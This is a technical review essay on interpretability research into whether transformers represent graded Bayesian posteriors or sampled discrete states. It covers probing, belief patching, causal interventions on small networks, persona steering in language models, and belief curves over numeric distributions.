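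A linear probe on the new transformer recovered the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49, and the probe's top choice was the true state 57.7% of the time. A gap is unsurprising because the new transformer had no access to Gemma's probabilities. A control network, trained on text where the state could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 and 52% on the same documents. The two networks performed alike before the first change of state in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This suggests that the new transformer's small advantage came from learning how the hidden state moves.

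The ring also appeared in how the network arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only text before the first change, and looked for a circle through the averages. The true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order's fit was unremarkable.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a hidden process from natural-looking text, but weaker evidence that it holds graded weights on the possible states. After enough tokens in one state, the correct posterior puts nearly all its probability on that state, so a network that settled on one state soon after each change would also match the posterior fairly well. Separate results for the uncertain stretches after each change would be more informative. Jerpelea also ran no interventions, so the study does not show that the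 network uses what the probe found.

### From a probe to a conclusion

The argument against sampling in these networks is short:

1. A forward pass involves no chance, so a given text always produces the same activations.
2. A researcher can read graded weights over several hidden states from the activations of a single run.
3. Therefore the run is not carrying one sampled state alone.

The first premise rules out a problem that neuroscientists face. A graded reading from a brain may be an average over trials that each held one sample, but repeated runs of a transformer are identical, so averaging them can't produce a graded reading. The first premise doesn't rule out a network that chooses one state based on irrelevant details of the text, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise. The word "alone" is also necessary because a network could hold both graded weights and a chosen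 state.

However, the belief is a function of the input, so the probe may be computing the belief itself, as it could with the network that had settled on squares. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether their network used its beliefs.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on four-state hidden Markov processes and compared them with otherwise identical networks with random weights. In the version with the clearest tokens, beliefs could be decoded almost as accurately from the untrained networks as from the trained ones. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded and correct beliefs was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones. A probe that used only the last four tokens, without a network, achieved 0.027.

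In such processes, the belief about the hidden state depends mostly on recent tokens, and even a network with random weights preserves much information about those tokens. A belief probe with an R² of 0.9 can therefore provide almost no evidence that a network has learned to infer anything. A large increase in R² during training is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the inferred belief.

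### Replacing one belief

Answering that question requires changing the belief and checking whether the predictions change correctly. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beliefs in Feedback* with a four-layer transformer that learned to predict the outputs of two artificial agents together. One agent was a version of Mess3 and the other was a two-state process, and each agent's output affected how the other behaved next.

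As with the five parallel processes, the network represented its beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of the residual stream. Linear probes recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992. When the agents swapped roles, R² was already at least 0.83 before training, so here too a good fit alone can be weak evidence of what the network learned.

The intervention, which they call belief patching, works as follows.

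1. Calculate the correct beliefs about both agents for 1,024 sequences.
2. Fit a linear map from these beliefs to the final layer's residual stream. This gives a matrix E for each agent, which says how the activations change when the belief about that agent changes.
3. Take a sequence in which the belief about one agent is b, and find the corresponding belief b′ in another, randomly chosen sequence.
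4. Add E(b′ − b) to the residual stream at the last position.
5. Compare the network's new prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives if only that belief has changed.

Since the researchers add a calculated vector and do not copy activations, this is closer to steering than to ordinary patching. They measured success by how much of the distance to the correct new prediction the edit covered:

gap closed = 1 − KL(edited prediction, target) / KL(original prediction, target)

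An edit with no effect scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The average was about 98%. (They left out pairs of sequences whose predictions were too similar to tell apart, which removed between 22% and 30% of them.)

Ehrlich and colleagues also moved the belief only part of the way from the old one to the new one. At the halfway point, the network's prediction was 16 to 56 times closer to the correct prediction for the intermediate belief than to the prediction for either the old or the new belief. If the final step responded only to which state was most probable, the prediction should have jumped from the old one to the new one.

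The edit's success depended on how it was constructed. Simply reversing the belief probes did not work well, apparently because probes sometimes find directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. This is an example of the objection about unused information, and a probe's accuracy would not have revealed it.

The method also failed in some cases. When one of the agents was a process in which one token appears only when the state resets, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three conditions. In the fourth, the score was −41%, meaning the edit moved the prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

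The experiment is also limited because the change was made after the final layer, where only a rescaling and the conversion into token probabilities remain. Editing there is close to editing the prediction itself. The result is strong evidence that the network's output depends on the graded quantity that the probes found, but it does not show that the network uses the old belief to compute the next one, as the update rule does. Testing this would require editing an earlier layer and following the effect on later tokens.

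### Would four discrete states do as well?

A network that seems to hold graded beliefs may instead move among a few discrete states, with the gradations being unimportant. Abdullah X designed *Markovian Circuit Tracing* to test such descriptions. His processes all had the same four hidden states but differed in how clearly the six visible tokens revealed them. He sorted each trained network's activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and asked three questions about the clusters.

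| Test | Clear tokens | Less clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the transition probabilities between clusters, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| The same, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Change in prediction after swapping in an activation from the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| The same, from a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from a state's token probabilities, before forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
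| The same, after forcing the matching cluster's average activation | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| The same, after forcing a wrong cluster's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

All the values are Kullback–Leibler divergences, so lower means more similar.

When the tokens are clear, the four clusters are a useful summary of the activations. Swapping activations within a cluster barely changes the prediction, while swapping them between clusters changes it a lot. But a posterior estimator would behave much the same way, because clear evidence keeps its posterior near a few typical values.

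The forcing test separates the two accounts better. If each cluster represented one definite state, forcing its average activation should give that state's token probabilities almost exactly. With clear tokens, a divergence of 0.323 remained. A posterior estimator should leave such a gap, because it never gives one state all the probability before the next token arrives. Even if the process had certainly just been in the first state, the estimator would give that state a probability of only 0.70 now. Blurred clusters could also explain some of the gap.

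The clusters also failed to capture everything relevant about the past. If they were complete states, the previous cluster would not help predict the next one once the current one was known. With clear tokens, the previous cluster still improved the prediction slightly, by 0.011 nats (the unit of prediction error with natural logarithms). X concludes that the benchmark does not support the claim that the network has literal discrete states.

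The results for unclear tokens are much less informative than they look. With these tokens, knowing the hidden state exactly improves next-token prediction by only about 0.019 nats over knowing just the overall token frequencies. X stopped training once a network was within 0.02 nats of the exact Bayesian predictor, and in this condition the networks finished 0.019 nats short of it. They may have learned little more than the frequencies, in which case they had neither discrete states nor graded beliefs for the test to find.

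### What the training goal rewards

A different objection is that these networks hold graded beliefs because they are trained to predict the next token, which rewards graded answers. A network trained on another task might not hold them.

Even a reward for best guesses alone favours keeping graded probabilities over the hidden states, provided the network must guess again later. Suppose a network trained on Mess3 were rewarded only for naming the current state correctly. After AB, the best answer is b, and the exact probabilities do not affect the reward for that answer. But if the network then treated b as certain and the next token were A, its updated belief would be 0.593 for b and 0.374 for a, so it would answer b again. The exact belief after ABA is 0.860 for a, so the best answer is a.

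Training puts less pressure on a network to represent every hypothesis if the network only has to answer one question at the end. It still has to weigh the evidence somewhere, but its last layer can hold a single answer without hurting performance. The process with two random bits and their comparison hints at this, since the final layer did not represent distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token. All the networks in these experiments learned by next-token prediction. If a network trained only on final answers did the same, a probe on its last layer would find one hypothesis even though earlier layers had weighed them all.

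## Changing a belief and checking everything that should follow

Belief patching changed a network's state just before the output, so little computation remained for the new belief to affect. A stricter test changes the belief earlier and checks more than one consequence. If a hidden cause has two effects, raising the probability of the cause should also change the prediction for an effect that has not appeared yet, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, ran this test on 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each.

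### One cause and two effects

The networks read symbols in groups of three. One symbol gives the value of a cause, X, and the other two give the values of its effects. Every value is plus or minus. X is plus half the time, and each effect matches X with probability p. The three contexts have p values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six symbols. The three symbols in a group come in random order, so X is hidden only until its symbol appears.

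Suppose p is 0.8 and the network has read one effect, a plus. X is then plus with probability 0.8. The other effect is plus if X is plus and the effect matches it, or if X is minus and the effect doesn't match, so the probability of a second plus is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the second effect is also plus, the odds that X is plus rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.941. If it is minus, the two effects cancel and the probability that X is plus returns to 0.5. Each plus adds log 4, or 1.386, to the log-odds that X is plus, and each minus subtracts the same amount.

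After one effect, the next symbol is equally likely to show X or the other effect, so an exact Bayesian would give probabilities of 0.40 for X plus, 0.10 for X minus, 0.34 for the other effect plus and 0.16 for the other effect minus. A single run therefore gives the predictions for both X and the other effect.

In one of each network's three contexts, Mohammadpour and Franke also never trained the network to predict X after both effects. The network could learn what two effects imply about X in the other two contexts, and what one effect implies in all three, but it had to work out the withheld combinations by analogy. They trained 15 networks for each choice of context.

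The trained networks' predictions matched the structure of the problem. Swapping the order of two symbols made little difference. Once X was known, the effect already seen should not have influenced the prediction for the other effect, and changing its value altered that prediction by no more than the networks' usual error. Changing the value of X shifted the prediction by 0.56 on average, against an ideal of 0.60.

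### How the networks add up the evidence

The mechanism has four steps.

1. Each symbol starts as an embedding, the vector that the network assigns to it before any layer has run. Part of this vector gives the symbol's role (X or one of the effects) and part gives its value. The plus and minus vectors lie further apart in contexts with a higher p, so the embedding already reflects how strong the evidence is.
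2. Attention roughly averages the symbols seen so far. Only one of each network's two attention layers matters, and how much weight it gives a symbol depends on position alone. When two symbols are present, each contributes 0.54 to 0.57 of what it contributes alone. Exact averaging would give 0.5 and addition would give 1.
3. The average has a position along a direction that separates plus from minus. Mohammadpour and Franke call it the belief coordinate. It has three levels: +1 if the effects seen so far favour plus, −1 if they favour minus, and 0 if they disagree.
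4. The final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the network turns it into token probabilities, amplifies the coordinate when two effects are present.

Step 2 takes an average, so two pluses give the same result as one, although the evidence is twice as strong. Step 4 has to solve this problem. Attention has this weakness in general because its weights always add up to 1. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer with no position information gives "10" and "1100" the same representation, since both are half ones and half zeros.

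The normalisation recovers the count from the length of the residual stream vector. It divides the vector by σ, the standard deviation of its 16 numbers, so a shorter vector is multiplied by a larger factor. The three role vectors add up to zero when measured from their common centre, so the average of any two is minus half the third. This makes the role part of the residual stream shorter after two symbols than after one. The belief coordinate stays the same length, so σ falls, and dividing by the smaller σ makes the output for X more confident.

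An idealised calculation shows why this can work so well. If all three role vectors have length r and everything else in the residual stream has length c, the boost from one effect to two agreeing effects is

√[(r² + c²) / (r²/4 + c²)]

If only the role vectors are present, so that c is 0, the boost is exactly 2, as Bayes' rule requires. If c is half of r, the boost is 1.58. In the actual networks, the normalisation supplied most of the boost and other components the rest.

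Something similar happens in much larger models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the final layer of LLaMA 2 that change how confident the output is while barely changing which token is most likely. They do this partly by changing the scale of the final normalisation.

### Does the network represent the posterior?

After attention, one plus and two pluses sit at about the same point on the belief coordinate, even though the posterior is 0.8 for one plus and 0.941 for two. No linear probe at this stage could correct this, because the state is almost exactly a sum of separate contributions from each symbol, and each contribution is roughly halved when there are two symbols. The gap between a probe's readings for plus and minus is therefore about the same after two matching symbols as after one, when it should double.

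The role part of the vector still contains information about the count. A nonlinear probe could combine this with the belief coordinate to recover the posterior, but the probe would then be doing the multiplication that the network does only at the end. The information needed to compute the posterior is available soon after attention, but the posterior itself appears only at read-out, as part of the prediction.

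The statement "the network represents the posterior" is true of the forward pass as a whole but misleading about the middle of it. I would still count these networks as posterior estimators, because the final step combines direction and count into graded weights that determine the output. But a researcher who looked only at the state after attention would find three levels and might conclude that the network represents the evidence only coarsely, even though its predictions distinguish one plus from two.

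Other networks divide the computation among their layers differently. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers to infer a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs from examples. Removing any one of the six layers raised the error more than tenfold, and the network seemed to narrow down the possibilities layer by layer.

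It can also be easy to find a belief-like quantity in a place where it has little effect on the model's behaviour. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the same researchers found an axis in several families of language model that tracks how uncertain the next-token prediction is. When they removed the axis from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the local pattern disappeared, but the model's Bayesian-looking behaviour did not worsen correspondingly. They concluded that the axis was a good place to read uncertainty from, but that the computation did not have to pass through it.

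### The joint intervention

Mohammadpour and Franke therefore changed the belief coordinate directly, adding a chosen number of units just after the relevant attention layer and letting the rest of the network run. One unit is the distance from balanced to plus. After one effect, they read off the log-odds of X (L_X) and of the unseen effect (L_Y). They treat this as a test of causal abstraction, which requires an edit to the network to have the same consequences as the corresponding edit to the Bayesian model.

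The two log-odds have to move together in a particular way. If X is plus with probability P, the unseen effect is plus with probability pP + (1 − p)(1 − P). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2P − 1). For any probability P with log-odds L, 2P − 1 equals tanh(L/2), so

tanh(L_Y/2) = (2p − 1) tanh(L_X/2)

With p at 0.8 and one plus already seen, the left side is 0.36, and so is the right side (0.6 × 0.6). If a push raises the probability of X from 0.8 to 0.941, the probability of the unseen effect should rise from 0.68 to 0.765. It should never exceed 0.8, however strong the push, because the effect fails to match X a fifth of the time even when X is certain.

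After one effect, adding one unit shifted the log-odds of X by slightly less than one real observation would. After two effects, adding one unit shifted them more, and the increase matched the one from the normalisation. The unseen effect followed the formula across the range of amounts added, most closely when p was 0.9.

The networks were less exact on the withheld combinations. They identified X as the missing symbol and the value the evidence favoured, but two agreeing effects moved the log-odds by less than twice as much as one. The drop in σ² between one effect and two was only 67% of its size in the fully trained contexts, so the normalisation gave a smaller boost. In the idealised case where c is 0, a shortfall of that size would reduce the boost from 2 to about 1.42, and with p at 0.8 the probability of X would be 0.88 instead of 0.94. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall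 to many small misalignments between components rather than a single fault.

The check on the unseen effect does not cover these withheld combinations, because after two effects X is the only symbol left and there is no second prediction to compare. The evidence that the two outputs change together comes only from runs with one effect, and every network had trained on such runs in every context.

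X is also less hidden here than a latent concept usually is, because its symbol appears in every group and the networks were trained directly to predict it. The test doesn't show that the networks treat X as a cause either, because a chain in which one effect causes X and X causes the other produces the same probabilities.

### What a sampled value would have done

Suppose a network instead sampled one value of X after seeing a plus, with plus sampled 80% of the time. A forward pass has no randomness, so the sample would have to depend on something irrelevant, which could be the earlier groups of symbols, since they carry no information about the current one. On a run where the sample was plus, the network would represent X as almost certainly plus and give the unseen effect a probability of 0.8. If later layers responded only to the sampled value, a small push towards minus would do nothing,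 but a large enough push would flip the value, and the probability of the unseen effect would drop from 0.8 to 0.2 at once.

But the coupling between the two outputs cannot by itself rule out a sampler, because the sampler would satisfy the formula both before and after the flip. When X is certain, tanh(L_X/2) is 1 or −1, and the unseen effect's probability of 0.8 or 0.2 gives 0.6 or −0.6, as the formula requires. Averaging the probabilities over runs doesn't reveal the sampler either, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 is again 0.68.

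Graded predictions on individual runs can distinguish a sampler from an estimator. The difference is clearest when two effects disagree, because a sampler would be at +1 on half the runs and −1 on the other half, while an estimator would be at 0 on every run. Mohammadpour and Franke averaged the activations over many different earlier groups before plotting them, which could in principle turn a mixture of +1 and −1 into 0. But they also compared the networks' predictions with the exact probabilities at each position, and the two were close in the trained contexts. A network that acted on a sampled value would have been far off on almost every run. They then transplanted the attention layer's output between runs, and this worked just as well when the earlier groups were different.

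The coupling is better evidence against another kind of network, whose two predictions don't depend on a common quantity. Such a network might have learned "after a plus, X is plus with probability 0.8" and "after a plus, the other effect is plus with probability 0.68" as unrelated facts. If it stored them along separate directions, a push along one would not change the other prediction.

### Would any smooth network pass?

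A neural network is mostly a smooth function, so a small change to its activations should produce a small change in its output. If so, the gradual response to the intervention isn't evidence of graded beliefs. A network that only ever used +1 and −1 might still give intermediate answers when someone set its activation halfway between them.

Large language models are not always this smooth. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports regions where changes to the activations barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it a lot. The regions are absent in randomly initialised models and appear during training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that they become more pronounced when there are more layers between the change and the measurement. The networks here have at most one layer after the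 edited one, so a smooth response was to be expected. The objection therefore holds for the gradual change taken alone.

The coupling is harder to explain away, though smoothness accounts for part of it. Training fixes both predictions after a plus and after a minus, and any roughly symmetrical network will put both near 0.5 halfway between the plus and the minus. A network with p at 0.8 could have L_Y proportional to L_X, with the ratio set by what it learned from one observed effect.

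| Log-odds of X, in units of one observation | Probability of X | Unseen effect, Bayes' rule | Unseen effect, proportional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.819 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.906 |

For pushes of up to one unit, the proportional network is almost indistinguishable from Bayes' rule. Beyond that it exceeds the ceiling of 0.8, so strong pushes are better at telling the two apart. Mohammadpour and Franke summarise their networks with a formula that multiplies the belief coordinate by one factor for X and another for the unseen effect. If those factors were constant, the formula would give the last column of the table. The bend needed to match Bayes' rule would have to come from the MLPs between the edit and the output, because the final normalisation divides both outputs by the same σ.

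The size of the errors gives a hint that the bend is real. For beliefs of up to about four units, a proportional network would come closest to Bayes' rule when p is 0.7, where the correct curve is straightest. The actual networks came closest at 0.9. (With much stronger beliefs a proportional network would also do best at 0.9, so this holds only for moderate pushes.)

### The same idea in a nine-billion-parameter model

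Tsvilodub, Waldis, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, tried a related intervention on Google's Gemma-2 9B. The model has to infer a user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time from earlier choices, then recommend one of three flights. One version had been trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users actually wanted. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%.

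Tsvilodub and colleagues injected a belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, by first averaging the model's activations over 500 examples where the assistant held that belief. They then blended the average into the residual stream at 33 tokens and eight consecutive layers. Changing a single token at a single layer had no effect on the recommendation. They scored the result by whether the recommendation changed when it should have under Bayes' rule and stayed the same when it shouldn't have changed, giving the two cases equal weight.

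The version trained on the assistant's recommendations scored 0.77. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, although probes could read beliefs from it too. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the answers. In the upper layers of the better model, probes still recovered the belief, but injecting a new one no longer worked, perhaps because the model had already used the original.

This is a weaker test than the one on the small networks because it checks only which flight ranks first. A model that held a single sampled preference could change its recommendation in the same way. Testing for graded beliefs would require using weaker injections and comparing the probabilities of all three flights with those given by Bayes' rule.

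## Steering a language model's belief

In their 2026 paper, Bigelow and colleagues steered language models at many strengths and recorded the probabilities of the models' answers. They derived a formula that predicts these probabilities from the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt.

### Adding up examples and steering

The experiment measured how readily a model adopts a persona, such as someone interested in science. The model answers yes or no to the question "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement. The prompt also contains up to 128 earlier questions with the answers the persona would give. Each persona has 1,000 statements, and the persona would say half of them, so a model that always answers yes matches the persona only half the time.

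The latent concept has two values, c for the persona and c′ for anything else. In terms of log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which Bigelow and colleagues write as a constant, b. The second is the evidence from the N examples. In the number game this evidence grew in proportion to N, but language models learn more slowly from long prompts. They therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α), which makes it γN^(1−α).

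To steer the model, they subtract its average activations for non-matching answers from its average activations for matching ones. They add this difference, d, to the residual stream with strength m. If the network reads its belief from the residual stream with a linear function, adding m·d changes the log-odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the prompt says. The full formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

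Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. (These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because the square root of 16 is 4. With m = 1 it needs only 4 examples, and with m = −1 it needs 36. In general, the crossover point is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Near this point, a little steering changes the answers a lot. With four examples, the probability of a matching answer is 0.12 at m = 0, 0.50 at m = 1 and 0.88 at m = 2.

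Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from measured learning curves, not from Bayes' rule. With the values above, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.13, whereas exact inference would count independent examples equally. An observer who suspected that the examples were related might also discount the later ones, but the formula is not derived from that assumption.

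Steering has been described as a change to the prior because it adds the same constant to the log-odds for every input. But an extra piece of evidence of fixed strength would have the same effect. A good fit therefore supports the claim that steering is additive, without showing whether it changes the prior or adds evidence.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect additivity. It proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's internal representation is approximately a weighted sum of the log-posteriors of many concepts, plus a constant. Adding a suitable vector to the representation would then add to a concept's log-posterior. But one condition is that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts, so the proof doesn't cover the middle of the learning curve, where the model is undecided and a sampler would differ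 most from a posterior estimator.

### How well the formula predicts

The five main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues chose them because models start with a low probability of adopting them and learn them within 128 examples, which makes the whole learning curve visible.

They used 25 values of N and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the matching answer. The fits used 29 of the strengths, presumably leaving out ±5 and ±10. This gave 725 averages for each persona and model, from which they estimated a, b, γ and α.

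They checked the formula by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the 29 strengths into ten groups of two or three neighbouring values. For each group, they fitted the formula to the other nine and used it to predict the answers at the strengths left out.

| Model | Layer steered | Correlation with left-out answers | Correlation with crossover points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
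| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 also gave a correlation of 0.98, although it needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

A high correlation is weak evidence for the formula here, because the probabilities rise from near 0 to near 1 as either steering or the number of examples increases, and any formula with roughly that shape will correlate well with them. Most of the left-out strengths also lay between strengths that were in the fit, and every value of N appeared in the fit. The crossover points are stronger evidence, because they show how many examples a given amount of steering can replace. If steering had worked much better in long prompts than in short ones, a constant a·m would probably have put the crossovers in the wrong places.

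Bigelow and colleagues also tried concepts that models adopt more readily, including interests in science and music and a desire to create allies. These concepts have a higher b in the formula. If b were 1 for an interest in science, the model would match the persona 73% of the time with no examples, and steering with a·m = −2 would lower this to 27%. The real models could also be steered this way, and the correlation was 0.87. It may be lower partly because probabilities that start high leave less variation to predict.

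In another task, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotated the labels, so each word stood for a different sentiment from usual. The steering vector was the difference between the normal and rotated labellings. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the formula still predicted its answers with a correlation of 0.96.

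The vector cannot work only by favouring one word, because in both kinds of task the correct word changes from question to question. The network's scores for yes and no are linear in the final residual stream, apart from a rescaling, so a vector that favours "yes" would steadily raise the log-odds of yes in almost any network, whatever it believed. But it would help on half of the persona questions and hurt on the other half. To help on both halves, the vector has to change something that the network later combines with the question. The layers that responded are at or slightly before the middle of each network, which leaves plenty of later computation to combine the two.

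Steering had no clear effect at most layers, and Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct did not respond clearly at all. Vectors made from prompts with several examples worked less well than vectors of the same length made from a single question. This is odd if the vectors represent belief, because seeing several examples of a persona should strengthen a model's belief in it. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for this result.

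The formula held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two main personas. With stronger steering, the formula failed, and the average probability of a matching answer moved to 0.5, even with very long prompts.

### What an average of 0.5 can hide

The formula describes averages because Bigelow and colleagues wanted to predict the model's behavior across a population of prompts, not on individual ones. But the average over 100 prompts can be 0.5 if the model gives the persona's answer a probability of 0.5 every time, or 0 on 50 prompts and 1 on the other 50.

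The steering curve doesn't separate these cases either. Suppose every prompt has its own threshold, and the probability of the matching answer jumps from 0 to 1 when the steering passes it. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the share of prompts past their threshold follows exactly the S-shaped curve in the formula. With a = 2, one more unit of steering from the midpoint raises the average over 100 prompts from 0.50 to 0.88. The formula fits equally well whether all 100 prompts moved from 0.50 to 0.88 or 38 of them switched from 0 to 1.

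In an intermediate case, half the prompts might have log-odds of −2 and the other half log-odds of 2, with steering adding exactly 1 to each. The average probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.61, a change of only 0.45 in log-odds. So even if every prompt follows the formula exactly, the fitted value of a can be less than half the value for each prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues report only averages of 100 probabilities, one per prompt, even in their appendices. Their results are therefore compatible with graded beliefs on every prompt and with all-or-nothing beliefs that differ between prompts. A list of the individual probabilities would distinguish the two, and would need no new experiment because the model had to compute them before they could be averaged. The only code the paper links to is a general-purpose steering library.

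A list full of zeros and ones would still need interpretation, because the prompts differ in both their examples and their final question. It would help to combine, say, ten sets of examples with ten final questions, half of which have yes as the matching answer. The three networks in the table below all average 0.5.

| Network | One prompt | Same examples, ten questions | Same question, ten sets of examples |
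|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the persona even odds every time | 0.5 | All 0.5 | All 0.5 |
| Settles on one persona for each set of examples | 0 or 1 | All 0 or all 1 | Half 0, half 1 |
| Always says yes | 0 or 1 | Half 0, half 1 | All 0 or all 1 |

Very strong steering could produce the network that always says yes. A model steered that strongly might be undecided on every question, or it might answer every question with the same word, and the average would be 0.5 in both cases.

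A network that settles on one persona for each set of examples could be a sampler, or it could be an estimator for which some sets are much stronger evidence than others. Reordering the same examples would help distinguish the two, since order should have little effect on an estimator. If the model switched between near-certainty for and against the persona as the order changed, and the share of orders favoring the persona roughly matched its posterior probability, the model would be behaving like a sampler.

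An intermediate probability on a single prompt would show that the answer is graded, but the uncertainty might be about the statement rather than the persona. Showing uncertainty about the persona requires several answers that move together correctly, as in the joint intervention on small transformers.

### A bell curve learned from numbers

When a model predicts a number, it gives a whole distribution, whose shape can reveal more about the hypotheses behind it than the single probability from a yes-or-no answer. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each number is a single token in this model, so the next-token probabilities directly show the probability the model assigns to each number.

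The model's predictions start out spread almost evenly. After about 100 numbers, they closely match the distribution that produced the numbers. They are also smoother than the data. When the standard deviation is 100, the predictions form a clear bell curve even though the 100 numbers themselves don't yet. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a prior that favors bell curves.

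They call the output a belief about μ and σ, but it is a posterior predictive, and the two differ a lot here. If σ is known to be 100, an exact observer who has seen 100 numbers has a posterior over μ with a standard deviation of 100/√100 = 10. The observer's prediction for the next number has a standard deviation of √(100² + 10²) = 100.5. If the observer used only the single best value for μ, that standard deviation would be 100. So after the model has seen enough numbers, its output looks almost the same whether it holds a posterior over μ or a single value.

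Sarfati and colleagues varied μ from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, and the internal states formed a smooth curve in the residual stream. When they varied σ instead, with μ fixed at 500, the states formed a second curve at roughly right angles to the first. Similar curves appeared in other models of the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

A linear probe identified which of nine means the model had seen, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But probes that distinguished two neighbouring means worked poorly on means further along the curve. The direction of a higher mean therefore changes along the curve, so no single steering vector can be right for the whole range.

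### When the mean jumps

Sarfati and colleagues then gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions moved quickly to 700, but their standard deviation rose above 100 and took about 300 tokens to come back down.

An observer who assumed all the numbers came from one fixed normal distribution would adapt far more slowly. After 300 new numbers, its predictions would have a mean of 392. After equally many old and new numbers, they would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not an ideal observer of this kind. It could still be a Bayesian observer that allows for sudden changes.

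Such an observer could also detect a change very quickly if it knew that the only possible means were 300 and 700. Even if it thought that a change had only one chance in 1,000 of happening at each number, a single 700 would make it 75% sure that the mean had changed, and a second would make it almost certain. The model stayed uncertain for much longer, probably because it had to work out the new mean and spread while the old numbers were still in its context, rather than choose between two known alternatives.

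A single process could explain why the mean and standard deviation change at different speeds. If the model puts weight w on the old distribution and 1 − w on the new one, its predictions have a mean of 700 − 400w and a standard deviation of √(100² + 400²w(1 − w)). When w is 0.05, the mean is 680, close to the new distribution's 700, but the standard deviation is 133, about a third higher than the new distribution's 100.

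This widening counts against a one-sample sampler, which would predict with a standard deviation of about 100 on every run, centred on either 300 or 700. The inference holds only if Sarfati and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for each run before averaging over runs, as their description suggests. The widening doesn't show that the model weighs hypotheses about the mean, because kernel density estimation would also widen the output after a jump, without any such hypotheses. That method puts a small bump at every number seen and adds the bumps together, and Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models do something like it.

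Another of their experiments makes it less plausible that the model uses a fixed version of that method, which would always give old numbers the same fading weight. When the sequence switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster with each switch. A fixed method would not have sped up, so the model seems to learn something about the switching itself.

### One peak or two

In principle, an intervention could show what the model does between two hypotheses. If an experimenter moves the model's state halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model might predict an even mixture of the two distributions, with peaks at 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. Or it might predict as though the mean were 500, with one peak and a standard deviation of 100.

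Sarfati and colleagues steered the states after the last layer. In straight steering, they took a state for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average states for 700 and 300. In curved steering, they moved the state along the curve through the average states for the means from 300 to 700.

Curved steering gave predictions close to a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so the output resembled a single hypothesis. Straight steering gave a much wider output when the mean reached 500. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), an independent reproduction on the forum LessWrong, confirmed this difference. (It could not reproduce how accurately one probe can be estimated from its neighbours, even with the original code, but the comparison of straight and curved steering doesn't depend on that.)

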